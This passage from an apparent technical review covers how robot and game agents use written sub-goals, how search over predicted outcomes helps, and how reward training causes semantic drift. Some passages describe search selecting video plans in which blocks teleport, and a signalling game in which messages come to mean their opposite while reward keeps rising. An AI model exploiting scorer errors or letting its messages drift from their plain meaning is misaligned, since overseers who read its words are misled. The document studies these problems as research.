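Because many games are drawn, an agent only as good as its opponent wins about 41% of the time. The best agent won about 17 percentage points more often than that. Half of this gain appeared when the executor treated each instruction as a single symbol, and the other half came from reading the words. The symbol-based executor treated all rare instructions as the same "unknown" symbol, so it could learn little from them. The word-based executors could apply what they had learned about "dragon" or "attack" from other sentences, which suggests that the second half of the gain came from structure shared between instructions.

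The half that came with symbols is harder to explain. The agent without language had no instructions to learn from and no controller, so extra supervision and run-time guidance could both have contributed. Memory accounts for some of the total, since the executor's win rate fell from 57.9% to 52.9% when it received only the current instruction instead of the usual last five. But older instructions can still be in effect in this game, because an order such as "keep scouting" can apply to one unit while the others do something new.

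Despite the word "generating" in the paper's title, the best controller chose from a fixed list of the 500 most common human instructions and did not compose new ones. Hu and colleagues left novel instructions to future work. A controller trained to produce instructions word by word won 54.8% of games. A longer list helped the word-based controller, which won 47.8% of games with 50 instructions and 57.9% with 500, but not the symbol-based controller, which won 44.6% with 50 and 43.1% with 500. The controller chose whatever a person would probably have written in that position, without predicting what would follow, and it sometimes ordered an attack with units that the agent did not have.

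### Learning a task from one demonstration

An agent can also use language to describe what it has just seen. In *One-Shot Learning from a Demonstration with Hierarchical Latent Language*, Weir, Yuan and colleagues (2022) showed an agent a single demonstration of an unfamiliar task, such as building a house on a field, and then asked it to do the same on a new map. They used DescribeWorld, a small grid world that resembles Minecraft.

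An agent that represented the demonstration as continuous vectors, with no text, completed 25.2% of the tasks. An agent that generated a description of the whole task and acted on it completed 65.1%, and one that also generated a description of each sub-goal completed 68.4%. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from describing the whole task, and describing the sub-goals added about three percentage points.

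That small average combines gains on some tasks with losses on others. Sub-goal descriptions raised success from 54.4% to 63.0% when the task was to build something on a given terrain, but lowered it from 61.2% to 37.9% when the agent had to cover all of a terrain. The number of steps in a covering task depends on the map, which may make the task harder to break down into a list. Given correct sub-goals, the executor completed 97.2% of tasks, so most failures came from wrong descriptions.

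The 40-point gap could be due to extra supervision, so it doesn't show that text is a much better representation than vectors. Weir and colleagues trained the text-using agents on synthetic descriptions matched to the demonstrations, while the agent without text had no such labels. A fairer comparison would use an agent that learned to predict the same descriptions but still acted on vectors.

The experiment also shows that shared structure can explain only so much. In some tests, Weir and colleagues withheld particular combinations of familiar words from training, so an agent might learn to build a pig barn and an iron shrine and then have to build a pig shrine. The agent that used only a task description completed 1.3% of tasks with withheld sub-tasks, even though it completed about 60% of tasks longer than any in its training. Words helped the agents in MiniRTS use rarely seen instructions,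 but in DescribeWorld they were not enough for an agent to use new combinations reliably.

### Training on the text and then leaving it out

Neither of these studies included an agent that trained on descriptions and then acted without generating any. In *π0.5* (2025), Black, Brown and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence made that comparison with a household robot. They had people label the sub-tasks in robot demonstrations and trained a single network to generate both sub-tasks and movements. Given an instruction such as "put away the dishes", the network first generates a sub-task such as "pick up the plate", and then generates movements from that sub-task and the camera images.

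In tests, the robot did tidying tasks in mock homes that were not in its training data. The full system, which trained on sub-task labels and also generated them at run time, did best. The second-best version trained on the same labels but generated none at run time, receiving only the overall instruction. A version never trained on these labels did significantly worse. Much of the benefit therefore came from the extra supervision, and generating the text added a smaller advantage.

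The other versions tested weaken the case that the robot needs the generated text as a plan. The version that generated no sub-tasks also did better than one in which a human expert chose them. When GPT-4, with no training on robot data, chose from a list of common sub-tasks, the robot did worse than in any other version, including the one with no sub-tasks. A sensible sub-goal helps little if the executor cannot follow it or if it comes at the wrong moment. Training on people's step-by-step verbal commands to the robot mattered a lot, although these made up only about 11% of the high-level examples for mobile robots.

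Even the small advantage of generating text may be partly an artefact. Lu, You and colleagues (2026) point out in *TacitVLA* that the network had learned to act on a sub-task description, which the test then removed. Some of the loss could come from the unfamiliar input. The text in *π0.5* may also carry information that the movement stage lacks, because the robot uses all four cameras to choose a sub-task but leaves out the rear one when it generates movements.

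To remove the first problem, Lu and colleagues trained versions of the same model that differed in whether the part producing actions could read the generated text. Write $c$ for the instruction, images and any stored history, $r$ for the text and $a$ for the action. The usual design is

$$r \sim p(r \mid c), \qquad a \sim \pi(a \mid c, r)$$

and theirs is

$$a \sim \pi(a \mid c)$$

In both the usual design and TacitVLA, the shared part of the network learns to generate the reasoning text $r$, but TacitVLA's action part never reads it. TacitVLA matched the usual design on all four benchmarks, which covered robot manipulation and driving, and improved by up to 17.1% on a version trained without reasoning text. This strongly favours the explanation that the text helps as extra supervision during training rather than as computation at run time. Skipping the text at run time also saves time,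 since generating it took 53% to 70% of each call on two of the benchmarks.

Training on sub-goals can be enough because the agent generates the description $r$ from $c$, which the action part already has, so the text can add processing but no new information. This argument applies to an agent that generates one description and acts on it immediately. An agent that generates several candidates and compares their predicted results would still need the text, or some substitute for it, at run time.

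### Does the extra processing help?

In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) trained some robot policies with reasoning text, in several ways, and others with meaningless filler tokens to test the effect of computation alone. They used LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks for a robot arm, then repeated the most promising comparisons on a real robot with tasks based on the Bridge dataset.

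| Use of text | LIBERO-90 | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| 200 filler tokens in training and at run time | 63.7% | not tested |
| Reads text in some training examples but does not learn to predict it | 70.3% | not tested |
| Learns to generate text first, then learns actions without it | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Learns to predict and use text, but generates none at run time | 76.4% | 60.4% |
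| Generates text at run time | 76.6% | 77.5% |

The filler tokens made the policy worse, so a longer sequence alone did not help this fairly small model (about a billion parameters). On LIBERO-90, a policy trained to predict the text gained nine points without generating any when it acted, while one that only received the text as input during training gained three. These results again suggest that the text helps by providing extra supervision.

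The best evidence that writing sub-goals down helps the agent act comes from the real robot. Generating text gave 77.5%, compared with 60.4% and 69.4% for the two policies that had trained on text but ran without it. Each figure has a standard error of about four points, so the lead over the 69.4% policy could be chance, but the lead over the 60.4% policy is less likely to be. Chen and colleagues suspect that the simulated tasks were narrow enough for the network to memorise the reasoning, whereas the real robot's training data was much more varied.

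This is evidence that computation at run time can help if the intermediate text is meaningful. It isn't necessarily evidence for sub-goals, because the text in these experiments also gave object positions and described the next movement. Policies that ran without the text tended to pick up the wrong object or hit an obstacle, which are the mistakes one would expect object positions to prevent.

A sub-goal alone may be too little text for a difficult task. In real-robot tests, *ThinkingVLA* (2026) compared a full model, which alternates written reasoning with a predicted image, with a version that generated only a sub-task description. Both succeeded 90% of the time at hanging up a cup, a single-step task. On long tasks, the full model scored 25 to 40 points higher than versions that generated only a sub-task or only a predicted image. The versions also differed in their training, so this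 comparison cannot show whether the gain came from the supervision during training or the computation when acting.

More recent tests in simulation mostly support the view that training on sub-goals matters more than writing them down while acting, though the gains are not large. *PDRVLA* compares a policy trained without reasoning text to one trained with it, and runs the second policy both with and without generating the text.

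| Setting | LIBERO, long tasks | LIBERO-Plus, long tasks | LIBERO-Plus, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on reasoning text | 92.8% | 65.2% | 79.6% |
| Trained on it, generates none | 96.0% | 69.9% | 79.3% |
| Trained on it and generates it | 95.6% | 68.7% | 79.1% |

LIBERO-Plus repeats the LIBERO tasks with changes such as camera angle, lighting and wording. Training on the text helped with long tasks but gave no overall benefit under these changes, and generating it did not help in any of the three columns. A separate model in *CoT-WAM* (2026) lost 0.55 points on LIBERO and 1.90 on LIBERO-Plus when trained without predicting task text. This also suggests that the text helps as extra supervision, but the evidence is weak.

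### How often does the agent need a new sub-goal?

*PDRVLA* also includes two tests of short sub-task descriptions by themselves. On LIBERO-Plus, the same trained policy succeeded 89.93% of the time without generating them and 90.23% of the time when it did, a difference of about 30 successes in 10,030 attempts. This is too small to show much benefit from generating the text.

The effect was larger on eight simulated kitchen tasks, such as loading a dishwasher or preparing coffee. The robot plans its movements in chunks of eight actions. A policy trained without sub-task descriptions in its input succeeded 26.25% of the time. A policy that used descriptions succeeded 32.25% of the time when it generated a new description for every chunk, 32.13% when it generated one every eight chunks, and 20.63% when it generated one every 32 chunks.

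The six-point gain could come from writing descriptions while acting or from training on them, because the policy did both. No test ran the same policy without its descriptions, which would have helped separate the two. Generating descriptions one-eighth as often made no difference on average, so the gain probably did not depend on the extra processing involved in writing each one. However, the score for selecting a cutting tool fell from 60% to 50%, while the score for arranging tea rose from 15% to 22%.

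The drop at 32 chunks also suggests that the descriptions influenced what the robot did. At that interval, 56.1% of new descriptions differed from the previous one, compared with 11.6% when the policy generated one for every chunk. The robot was often working from an outdated description, and it did worse than a policy with no descriptions. So a policy that has learned to rely on written sub-goals needs them to be up to date, even if another policy could have learned to manage without them.

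### Text as memory

Memory is the one role of written sub-goals that training on them cannot replace. A robot told to press a button four times sees much the same image after two presses as after three. If nothing records the count, the robot cannot recover it from the current image, however much it has trained on descriptions.

For tasks like this, Lu and colleagues have the agent keep a written list of the sub-tasks it has attempted. The action part reads the past entries, and the agent generates the new one while the robot is already moving. This was as successful as generating the entry first, which indicates that the agent needs text from earlier steps but not about the current one. Their comparison with a model that had no reasoning text is less clear on these tasks, because that model lacked both the training labels and the written list.

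*AgentMem* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates memory from the executor more cleanly. Its controller stores past sub-goals, short facts and selected images, while the executor receives only the current command, camera images and the robot's state. The written records recovered much of the benefit of memory, and adding past images improved results further. These results are evidence that memory helps, and they suggest that a list of sub-goals leaves out details that matter later.

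What the agent writes in the list also matters. *MEM* (2026) describes robots that carry out tasks lasting up to fifteen minutes, such as cleaning a kitchen. The robots did worse without their written long-term memory, and storing every past instruction worked significantly less well than having the model write a summary. Suppose a robot fails to grasp a knife three times and then succeeds. A plain list would contain "pick up the knife" four times, which rarely happens in successful demonstrations, so the policy has had little training on what to do next. A summary can leave out the failed attempts and record only that the robot now has the knife.

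## How can an agent search over its own sub-goals before acting?

Most of the controllers described so far generate one sub-goal, pass it to the executor and wait for the next camera image. That image may show that the sub-goal was wrong, but only after the robot has acted on it, for example by pouring milk into the wrong cup. An agent could avoid some of these mistakes by considering several sub-goals and predicting the result of each before acting.

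An agent needs four parts to search over its own sub-goals: a proposer to generate candidate descriptions, a world model to predict their results, a value model to score those results, and a search rule to decide which candidates to extend with further steps and which to drop. For "slice a tomato", the proposer might generate "open the drawer" and "turn on the tap". The world model would predict an open drawer with a knife in it and a running tap, and the value model should score the open drawer higher.

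A controller that only generates text can propose sub-goals, but it has no world model or value model, so sampling more lists from the controller of Sharma and colleagues would not have exposed the problem with slicing a bowl. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) identifies the same problem in chain-of-thought reasoning. The model writes a series of actions without tracking the state that each produces, and it has no reward to guide it towards the goal.

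### SayCan and the chance of success

An early robot system added a score but no prediction. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built SayCan for a one-armed mobile robot in an office kitchen. The robot had a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "find a sponge" or "pick up the apple". To choose the next one, SayCan multiplied two probabilities:

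$$\tau^{*}=\arg\max_{\tau\in T}\; p(\tau\mid g,\tau_{<i})\;\, p(\text{success}\mid o,\tau)$$

Here $T$ is the list of skill descriptions. The language model PaLM supplied $p(\tau\mid g,\tau_{<i})$, the probability that description $\tau$ is the next step for instruction $g$ after the steps $\tau_{<i}$. A value function trained by reinforcement learning estimated the chance that the robot would complete the skill, given its camera image. Suppose someone asks for an apple and none is in view. "Pick up the apple" might get 0.5 from the language model and 0.05 from the value function, while "find an apple" gets 0.3 and 0.9. The products are 0.025 and 0.27, so the robot chooses "find an apple".

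In a mock kitchen, human raters judged SayCan's choice of skills correct for 84% of 101 instructions, compared with 67% when the language model chose alone. The robot completed 74% of the instructions using SayCan. The success estimates mattered most for 11 instructions that depended on the current situation, such as putting a can on the counter when the robot might or might not already be holding it. SayCan chose correctly for seven of these (64%), compared with two (18%) for the language model alone.

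SayCan picks a skill, carries it out and picks again without first predicting the resulting situation, so it does not search. For example, a one-armed robot that takes a bag of chips out of a drawer cannot close the drawer until it has put the bag down. SayCan's success estimate for "close the drawer" can reflect this only once the robot is holding the bag.

### Predicting the next state, in words and in video

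Hao and colleagues used one language model, LLaMA-33B, both to judge moves and to predict their effects in Blocksworld. Given a description of the blocks and a move such as "pick up the orange block", the model described how the blocks would be arranged afterwards. Each move's score combined the model's probability for the move with the number of goal conditions that the predicted state met. The candidate moves came from the rules of the puzzle, so the model did not have to invent any.

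Their search rule was Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of predicted states. It repeatedly follows a promising branch to its end, predicts what lies beyond, and uses the resulting reward to update its estimates for the moves that led there. At each state $s$ it follows the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

$Q$ is the estimated future reward, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the state, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried the action in that state, and $w$ sets how much to favour less-tried actions. Suppose $w=1$ and the search has visited a state ten times, trying one move eight times and another twice. The estimated rewards are 0.6 for the first move and 0.5 for the second. The totals are 1.14 and 1.57, so the search tries the second move next.

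LLaMA-33B solved 64% of problems with this search, averaged across sets that needed two, four or six steps, and almost none with chain of thought alone. Corrêa and colleagues found that newer language models solve much harder problems of this kind without any external search, so Blocksworld no longer shows that search is needed. But a kitchen has no written rules that determine what a step will do, so an agent there has to predict the result using a model that has learned how objects behave.

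*Video Language Planning* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used a video model to search over sub-goals before acting. A vision-language model generated short text actions, and the video model generated clips of each one being carried out. A second vision-language model estimated from the last frame of each clip how many steps remained before the goal. The search extended the clips with the fewest steps left and periodically replaced its worst plan with a copy of its best.

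The main tests involved pushing coloured blocks around a table, and the hardest goal was to arrange them in a line. When the system started from photographs of a real table and generated one action and one clip at a time, 4% of its video plans ended in a proper line. This rose to 56% when it generated four actions at a time, with four clips of each, and developed two plans in parallel. People judged these results by watching 50 generated videos per condition, but a robot cannot always follow a convincing video. In simulation, 66% of the plans for lines looked right, but the agent completed only 16% of the lines. Search still helped with execution, since the agent completed none with a smaller search that looked just one step ahead.

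### How τ0-VLA chooses a subtask

*τ0-VLA* (Cai, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of search to household tasks that last up to twelve minutes. Its controller keeps a written memory of what the robot has done and searches only when its direct answer looks uncertain. At each decision, a proposal model reads the instruction, the memory, the previous subtask and the current images, then updates the memory and generates a subtask.

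A rule then decides whether to search. It averages the probabilities of all the tokens (words or parts of words) that the model has generated. For the memory text, it also averages the gap between the model's scores for its best and second-best choices of token. If either average is at or below a threshold, the controller searches. Otherwise, the robot acts on the subtask directly. The rule takes almost no extra computation because the model has already computed these numbers. But it measures the model's confidence in its wording, so a confident mistake such as "slice the bowl" would go to the executor without a search.

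When the controller searches, the proposal model generates several candidate subtasks. For each one, the world model, which started as an image-editing model, uses the current head-camera image to generate an image of the scene after the subtask. The value model takes the instruction, the candidate and the predicted image, and picks one of five grades from "clearly wrong" to "clearly correct", which correspond to numbers between 0.05 and 0.95.

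The agent uses beam search, which adds up the scores along each sequence and keeps only a fixed number of the best sequences (the beam width). It then extends these, using the predicted pictures in place of camera images. The table shows two rounds for "slice a tomato", with invented scores, three proposals per branch and a beam width of two.

| Sequence | Total score | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| "open the drawer" | 0.7 | yes |
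| "pick up the tomato" | 0.6 | yes |
| "turn on the tap" | 0.1 | no |
| "open the drawer", "pick up the knife" | 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6 | yes |
| "open the drawer", "pick up the spoon" | 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 | no |
| "open the drawer", "close the drawer" | 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 | no |
| "pick up the tomato", "put the tomato on the board" | 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 | yes |
| "pick up the tomato", "open the drawer" | 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 | no |
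| "pick up the tomato", "slice the tomato" | 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 | no |

A third round would extend the two remaining sequences with three proposals each. The search would then have made 3 + 6 + 6 = 15 predictions, compared with 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 if it had kept every branch. Each prediction also needs a proposal and a score, which makes 45 calls to the models in total. However, beam search can drop a sequence that starts with a necessary but unpromising step, such as moving the tomato away to get at the knife underneath.

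A reflective model receives the surviving sequences, their final pictures and their scores, along with the memory and the real camera images. It then generates the subtask that the executor will follow. This may be one of the candidates or something new, and it need not come from the highest-scoring sequence. The rest of the imagined sequence has no further effect, and the next decision starts from a new camera image. All of this happens in the background, so the robot continues with its previous subtask during a slow search.

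### Did search help the robots?

In the most informative test, the robot sorted four books of different heights in four slots, swapping two at a time until they ran from tallest to shortest. Only six swaps are possible, and three are always enough, but no single sequence works for every starting order. When the starting order was absent from the training data, the controller chose the correct next swap 50.0% of the time without search and 74.0% with it. Cai and colleagues report that search also gave the highest accuracy for familiar starting orders, for making milk tea and for cleaning a room.

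They also tested a simpler method that generated several candidates, predicted one picture for each and chose the candidate with the highest score. It got 57.5% on the unfamiliar starting orders, so predicting and scoring a single step added 7.5 points. The other 16.5 came from looking further ahead and adding the reflective model, but no experiment measured these two effects separately. The reflective model sees the real image and learned from correct answers, so some of its contribution may come from considering the problem a second time rather than from the predicted pictures.

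The accuracy figures are probably too low for every method, because the language model that graded the answers, GPT-5.4, compared each one with the step recorded in the data and counted valid alternatives as wrong. For example, if three books have all changed places with one another, swapping any two is a good first step, but only one of those swaps matches the recorded step.

Cai and colleagues also varied the amount of computation used for search in the books and milk tea tasks. Accuracy rose quickly at first and then levelled off. On physical robots, with ten trials per condition, search improved performance on all three tasks they tried.

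| Task | Successes without search | Successes with search |
|---|---|---|
| Making milk tea | 5/10 | 7/10 |
| Sorting books | 6/10 | 9/10 |
| Cleaning a room | 5/10 | 7/10 |

Two more successes in ten trials could easily be luck. The combined result, 23 out of 30 with search against 16 out of 30 without, is better evidence, but a gap that large would still arise by chance about one time in ten if search made no difference. The milk tea result is also somewhat puzzling because, without search, the robot failed when putting on the lid or inserting the straw, after it had done everything else. Choosing a better subtask doesn't make the gripper more precise, though it might prompt another attempt. Search is a more natural fit for arranging books because the right step changes with the arrangement.

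The same paper reports a larger improvement that did not come from search. Cai and colleagues turned search off and tested two executors on four long tasks. The one that received the whole instruction succeeded in 11 of 40 trials, and the one that received subtasks from the controller succeeded in 18. The biggest change was in cooking tomatoes and eggs, which went from no successes to four out of ten. Salt leaves almost no visible trace on the food, so the executor working from the whole instruction tended to add it repeatedly or leave it out, and either mistake made the trial a failure. The controller had a written record that it had already added the salt.

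Xu, Li and Ye (2026), in *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models*, found a similar effect in a system with written memory and no search. In a simulated task, a robot had to pick up a radio, press its button and put it down. Without memory, the policy picked up the radio and put it down without pressing the button. On a package-sorting task, memory raised average stage completion from 41.7% to 63.9%.

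Search over predicted pictures could not have solved the salt problem by itself. Salted and unsalted eggs look the same in a picture, and the value model in τ0-VLA does not receive the memory as input, so it cannot distinguish a needed "add the salt" from a repeated one. The proposal and reflective models do receive the memory, so they have to prevent the mistake.

### How many steps ahead are worth predicting?

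After the first step of a search, every prediction starts from another prediction. Let $e_d$ be the error in the predicted state after $d$ steps, $\varepsilon$ the largest new error that a step can add, and $L$ the most by which a step can multiply an existing error. Then

$$e_d \le L\,e_{d-1}+\varepsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad e_D \le \varepsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{D-1})$$

With $L=1.5$, the error limit is 4.75 times $\varepsilon$ after three steps and about 49 times after eight. With $L=0.5$, it never reaches twice $\varepsilon$. Both kinds of error occur in a kitchen. A predicted picture with the wrong shade of light on the counter doesn't affect later steps, but one that shows the knife in the gripper when it would have slipped makes every later step in that branch worthless.

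*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes several ways to reduce this build-up of error and concludes that none eliminates it. Its effect varies between systems. In *InJePA* (2026), which searches over non-verbal sub-goals for navigation, the error in predicted states grew by 19% between the fourth and eighth steps. The agent reached its destination 64% of the time when planning four steps ahead and 58% when planning eight. But *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) found that extending the predictions until they reached the target still improved control, though less than perfect predictions would have.

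Prediction error may not be what limits planning. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) measured a world model whose error almost tripled over 15 planning steps but was still only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves. The planner looked only five steps ahead, so it left some of the model's usable predictions unused. Accurate one-step predictions also do not guarantee good plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a world model on a longer task, and the two with the most accurate one-step predictions produced plans that performed worse than random actions.

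These four studies tested searches over movements or other non-verbal steps. A sub-goal in words covers many movements, so a few predictions can span a whole task. In *Seeing Farther and Smarter*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured how much prediction errors hurt performance in this kind of search. Their simulated robot assembled interlocking pieces using actions such as "pick up" or "insert" followed by the name of an object, and its search looked five actions ahead.

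| Source of predicted images | Learned scores | Exact scores |
|---|---|---|
| Learned world model | 81.2% | 83.2% |
| The simulator itself | 82.8% | 84.8% |

Replacing both learned parts with exact ones gained only 3.6 points, so most of the remaining failures had some other cause. How the agent used its predicted futures mattered more. Considering one future gave 79.4%. Generating actions from several futures gave 75.4% when the agent chose the most probable action and 73.8% when it took a majority vote. Combining the futures while the model was generating its answer gave the 81.2% result. The predictions may have been good partly because scripts carried out the actions and training used an expert program with full access to the simulator.

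Search can also make errors worse by selecting for them. Du and colleagues found that their search could favour clips in which blocks teleported to their intended positions, so they discarded any clip that raised the score by a suspicious amount. Subtler errors have the same effect. Suppose several candidates are equally good and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the highest-scoring of three candidates is overrated by about 0.08, and the highest-scoring of fifteen by about 0.17. A wider search therefore needs a better value model to benefit fully from the extra candidates.

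Cai and colleagues dealt with some of this in training by generating sequences of predicted pictures, each based on the one before, and training the value and reflective models on them. The training data therefore included the world model's typical errors. Frequent replanning also helps, because each new camera image replaces the accumulated predictions. *PILOT* (October 2026) also replans, but it uses a video model to supply a picture of the next sub-goal and searches over movements that would reach it.

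Even a search that looks only one sub-goal ahead is open to another kind of error. The world model in τ0-VLA was trained on images from the start and end of subtasks to predict how the scene looks once a subtask is complete. For "pick up the knife", it should show a knife in the gripper even if the robot would probably drop it. SayCan, by contrast, estimates whether a skill will succeed but not what will follow. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) combines the two in a tree search that predicts the state after each sub-goal and scores it by its estimated chance of eventually leading to success. That estimate is learned from both failed and successful demonstrations.

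### Are these the agent's own descriptions?

τ0-VLA is designed to meet the stricter definitions of planning, since it compares sequences by their predicted consequences and its reflective model can replace a faulty proposal. It also generates its subtasks freely, whereas SayCan and Yang and colleagues' system choose from fixed sets of actions.

The agent's sub-goal descriptions are its own only in a limited sense, because every part of the controller learned from annotated demonstrations. The annotations divided each recording into subtasks and described each one in text. The proposal model learned to generate those descriptions, and the world model learned from the images at the boundaries between subtasks. The reflective model's training target was always the next annotated subtask. The agent can combine what it learned to describe a new situation's sub-goals in new sentences, but the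 annotations determined what counts as a step.

The value model raises a more serious doubt about whether this is planning. Cai and colleagues trained it by grading candidates against the annotated next step, so a high score may mean that a demonstrator would take that step next, not that the step leads towards the goal. The value model does receive the predicted picture, but they don't report testing whether the chosen subtask changes when the picture is removed or altered, for example to show a locked drawer. For now, the improvement on unfamiliar book orders is the best evidence against recitation.

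Without annotated steps, such an agent would first need to find and label the steps in its demonstrations, either by inference, as in (SL)³, or with a vision-language model. Search requires more precise labels than acting does. An executor can use the scene to work out what "adjust" means, but a world model has to predict one result from the phrase. If the labels use "adjust" for both straightening a cup and tightening its lid, the predicted picture could show either. The world model could learn from the start and end of each inferred segment, and Du and colleagues note that a video model can also learn object motion from unlabeled clips.

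The value model is harder to train this way because there is no annotated next step to grade against. Du and colleagues trained theirs to predict how many steps were left in a successful recording, while Park and colleagues trained theirs on whether whole attempts succeeded or failed. Neither method requires text describing the correct next step, but someone or something still has to identify the successful attempts.

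In *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model*, Chen, Moutakanni and colleagues (2025) came closest to removing human step labels. They used one model to caption about 180,000 videos and another to turn the captions into goals, actions and descriptions of how each action changed the world. A third model learned to predict these from video, so its predicted states are sentences, such as one describing a skillet that has gone from cold to hot.

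They trained their value model, which they call a critic, on examples that a program could make automatically. The program extended part of a plan with either the real next steps or steps from an unrelated task, and it shuffled the steps of some plans. The critic learned to give higher scores to the real continuation and the original order. They then used it to select the highest-scoring of 20 generated plans.

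The descriptions of state changes made the critic more accurate. It correctly identified the point at which a plan had achieved its goal 96.9% of the time with them and 88.1% with the actions alone. On first-person kitchen recordings, a type of video absent from its training, removing the descriptions lowered its accuracy from 90.1% to 64.0%.

It is less clear whether the search produced better plans. Human judges compared pairs of plans from different systems, but no robot carried out any of them. On the Elo scale used for chess players, the plans the critic rated best scored 1261 and the plans it rated worst scored 992. This difference shows that people broadly agree with the critic, but it doesn't measure how much search improves on the model's ordinary first answer.

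The automatic examples also don't specifically teach the critic to reject "slice the bowl," which does not come from an unrelated task and need not be out of order. To learn this, the critic would need examples of steps that look right for the task but still fail, and these are rare in instructional videos.

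## Do the descriptions keep their meaning when the agent is trained for reward?

Most of the agents described so far learned by imitation, which tends to limit them to the skill of whoever they imitated. Reinforcement learning can take an agent beyond that limit. The agent receives a reward when it succeeds, and training adjusts its controller and executor so that it succeeds more often. But the reward depends only on what the agent does. If the controller generates "fetch the spoon" and the executor then fetches the knife that the task needs, the reward does not correct either of them.

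This matters for planning because people and models other than the two networks also use the words, and they still go by the ordinary meaning. A person who reads "fetch the spoon" would reject a plan that works. A world model that learned the phrase from human labels would predict a spoon in the gripper, so a search using it would compare outcomes that this executor will not produce.

### A game with two messages

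Jacob and colleagues first studied semantic drift in about the simplest possible setting for a latent language policy, a signalling game of the kind the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. The controller sees a triangle or a square, each half the time, and sends the message "push red" or "push blue". The executor sees only the message and presses the red or the blue button. The pair earns a reward for pressing red after a triangle or blue after a square.

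One number describes each player. $\theta_C$ is the probability that the controller sends "push red" for a triangle, and also that it sends "push blue" for a square. $\theta_E$ is the probability that the executor presses the button named in the message. The pair presses the right button if both players follow English or if both reverse it:

$$P(\text{right button})=\theta_C\,\theta_E+(1-\theta_C)(1-\theta_E)$$

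This equals 1 when both numbers are 1, and also when both are 0. Training moves each number in the direction that raises the reward. Leaving out a constant that affects only the speed of learning, the gradients are

$$\frac{d\theta_C}{dt}=\theta_E-\tfrac12,\qquad \frac{d\theta_E}{dt}=\theta_C-\tfrac12$$

Whatever its own leaning, each player moves towards the code the other leans towards, either English or the reversed code. If they start out leaning opposite ways, both end up using the code favoured by the player that started further from one half. Proposition 1 of Jacob and colleagues states that if the two starting values add up to less than 1, both players end at 0, where each message means the opposite of what it means in English.

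Take a controller that starts at 0.3 and an executor that starts at 0.6. Pretraining has given the executor roughly the right meanings, but the sum is only 0.9. Solving the equations gives

$$\theta_E(t)=0.5-0.05\,e^{t}+0.15\,e^{-t}$$

until one of the players reaches 0, after which the other soon follows.

| Training time | Controller | Executor | Chance of the right button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 46% |
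| 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 53% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 77% |
| 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

At first the executor presses the named button more than half the time, but by the end it always presses the other one. The chance of success never falls during training, so someone who watched only the reward would see ordinary, successful training. With the same executor, a controller that started at 0.45 would have ended up using the button names with their English meanings.

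Freezing the executor would protect the meanings but limit the pair to 60% success at best, because an executor frozen at 0.6 presses the wrong button four times in ten even when the controller always sends the right message.

### Why a second task helps

To help the descriptions keep their meaning, Jacob and colleagues have one executor serve several controllers, each with its own task. They took the idea from research on human languages, in which words tend to last longer when more people use them and use them often.

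In the signalling game, the second task reverses the rewards, so that blue is right after a triangle and red after a square. It has its own controller but uses the same executor. Let $\theta_{C2}$ be the probability that this new controller sends "push red" for a triangle or "push blue" for a square. In the second task, a controller that uses English correctly should therefore end at 0. The gradients become

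$$\frac{d\theta_{C1}}{dt}=\tfrac12\big(\theta_E-\tfrac12\big),\qquad \frac{d\theta_{C2}}{dt}=-\tfrac12\big(\theta_E-\tfrac12\big),\qquad \frac{d\theta_E}{dt}=\tfrac12\big(\theta_{C1}-\theta_{C2}\big)$$

Suppose both controllers start at 0.3 and the executor again starts at 0.6. Each controller sends "push blue" for a triangle 70% of the time, which is mostly wrong for the first task and mostly right for the second. Their pulls on the executor cancel out, so at first it does not move. Meanwhile, the executor's slight preference for English pushes the first controller up and the second one down. Now the difference between them is positive, and the executor starts to rise:

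$$\theta_E(t)=0.5+0.1\cosh\!\big(t/\sqrt2\big)$$

The cosh function starts at 1 and only grows, so the executor's probability of pressing the named button rises until it always presses it. Proposition 2 shows more generally that the executor never drifts if this probability starts above one half and the two controllers start at the same value, whatever that value is.

The second controller prevents drift only under narrow conditions. With the executor at 0.6, drift returns if the second controller starts more than about 0.14 above the first, for example at 0.45 when the first is at 0.3. The tasks also have to need different actions. If both had rewarded red after a triangle, two controllers at 0.3 would have moved the executor to the reversed code just as one did. Jacob and colleagues also acknowledge that giving each player a single number builds in the assumption that different messages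 should cause different behaviour, so this executor can swap two meanings but cannot learn to press red for both messages.

### What happened in MiniRTS

Jacob and colleagues tested the remedy with neural networks in MiniRTS, the strategy game for which Hu and colleagues had collected written instructions. The controller and executor first imitated people and then learned from the result of each game, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or draw. The controller still chose from the 500 most common human instructions, so its sentences stayed grammatical and only their meaning could change.

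The extra tasks were versions of the game with different rules about which units beat which. For example, swordsmen are weak against cavalry in the original game but strong against them in one variant. Some agents trained on a single version. In other agents, one executor trained with three controllers, each playing its own version.

| Version played | Imitation only | Reinforcement learning on that version | Reinforcement learning on three versions |
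|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.3% | 65.7% | 76.5% |
| Variant G | 11.6% | 73.0% | 75.7% |
| Variant H | 26.2% | 82.2% | 79.4% |
| Variant J | 14.6% | 87.2% | 91.2% |

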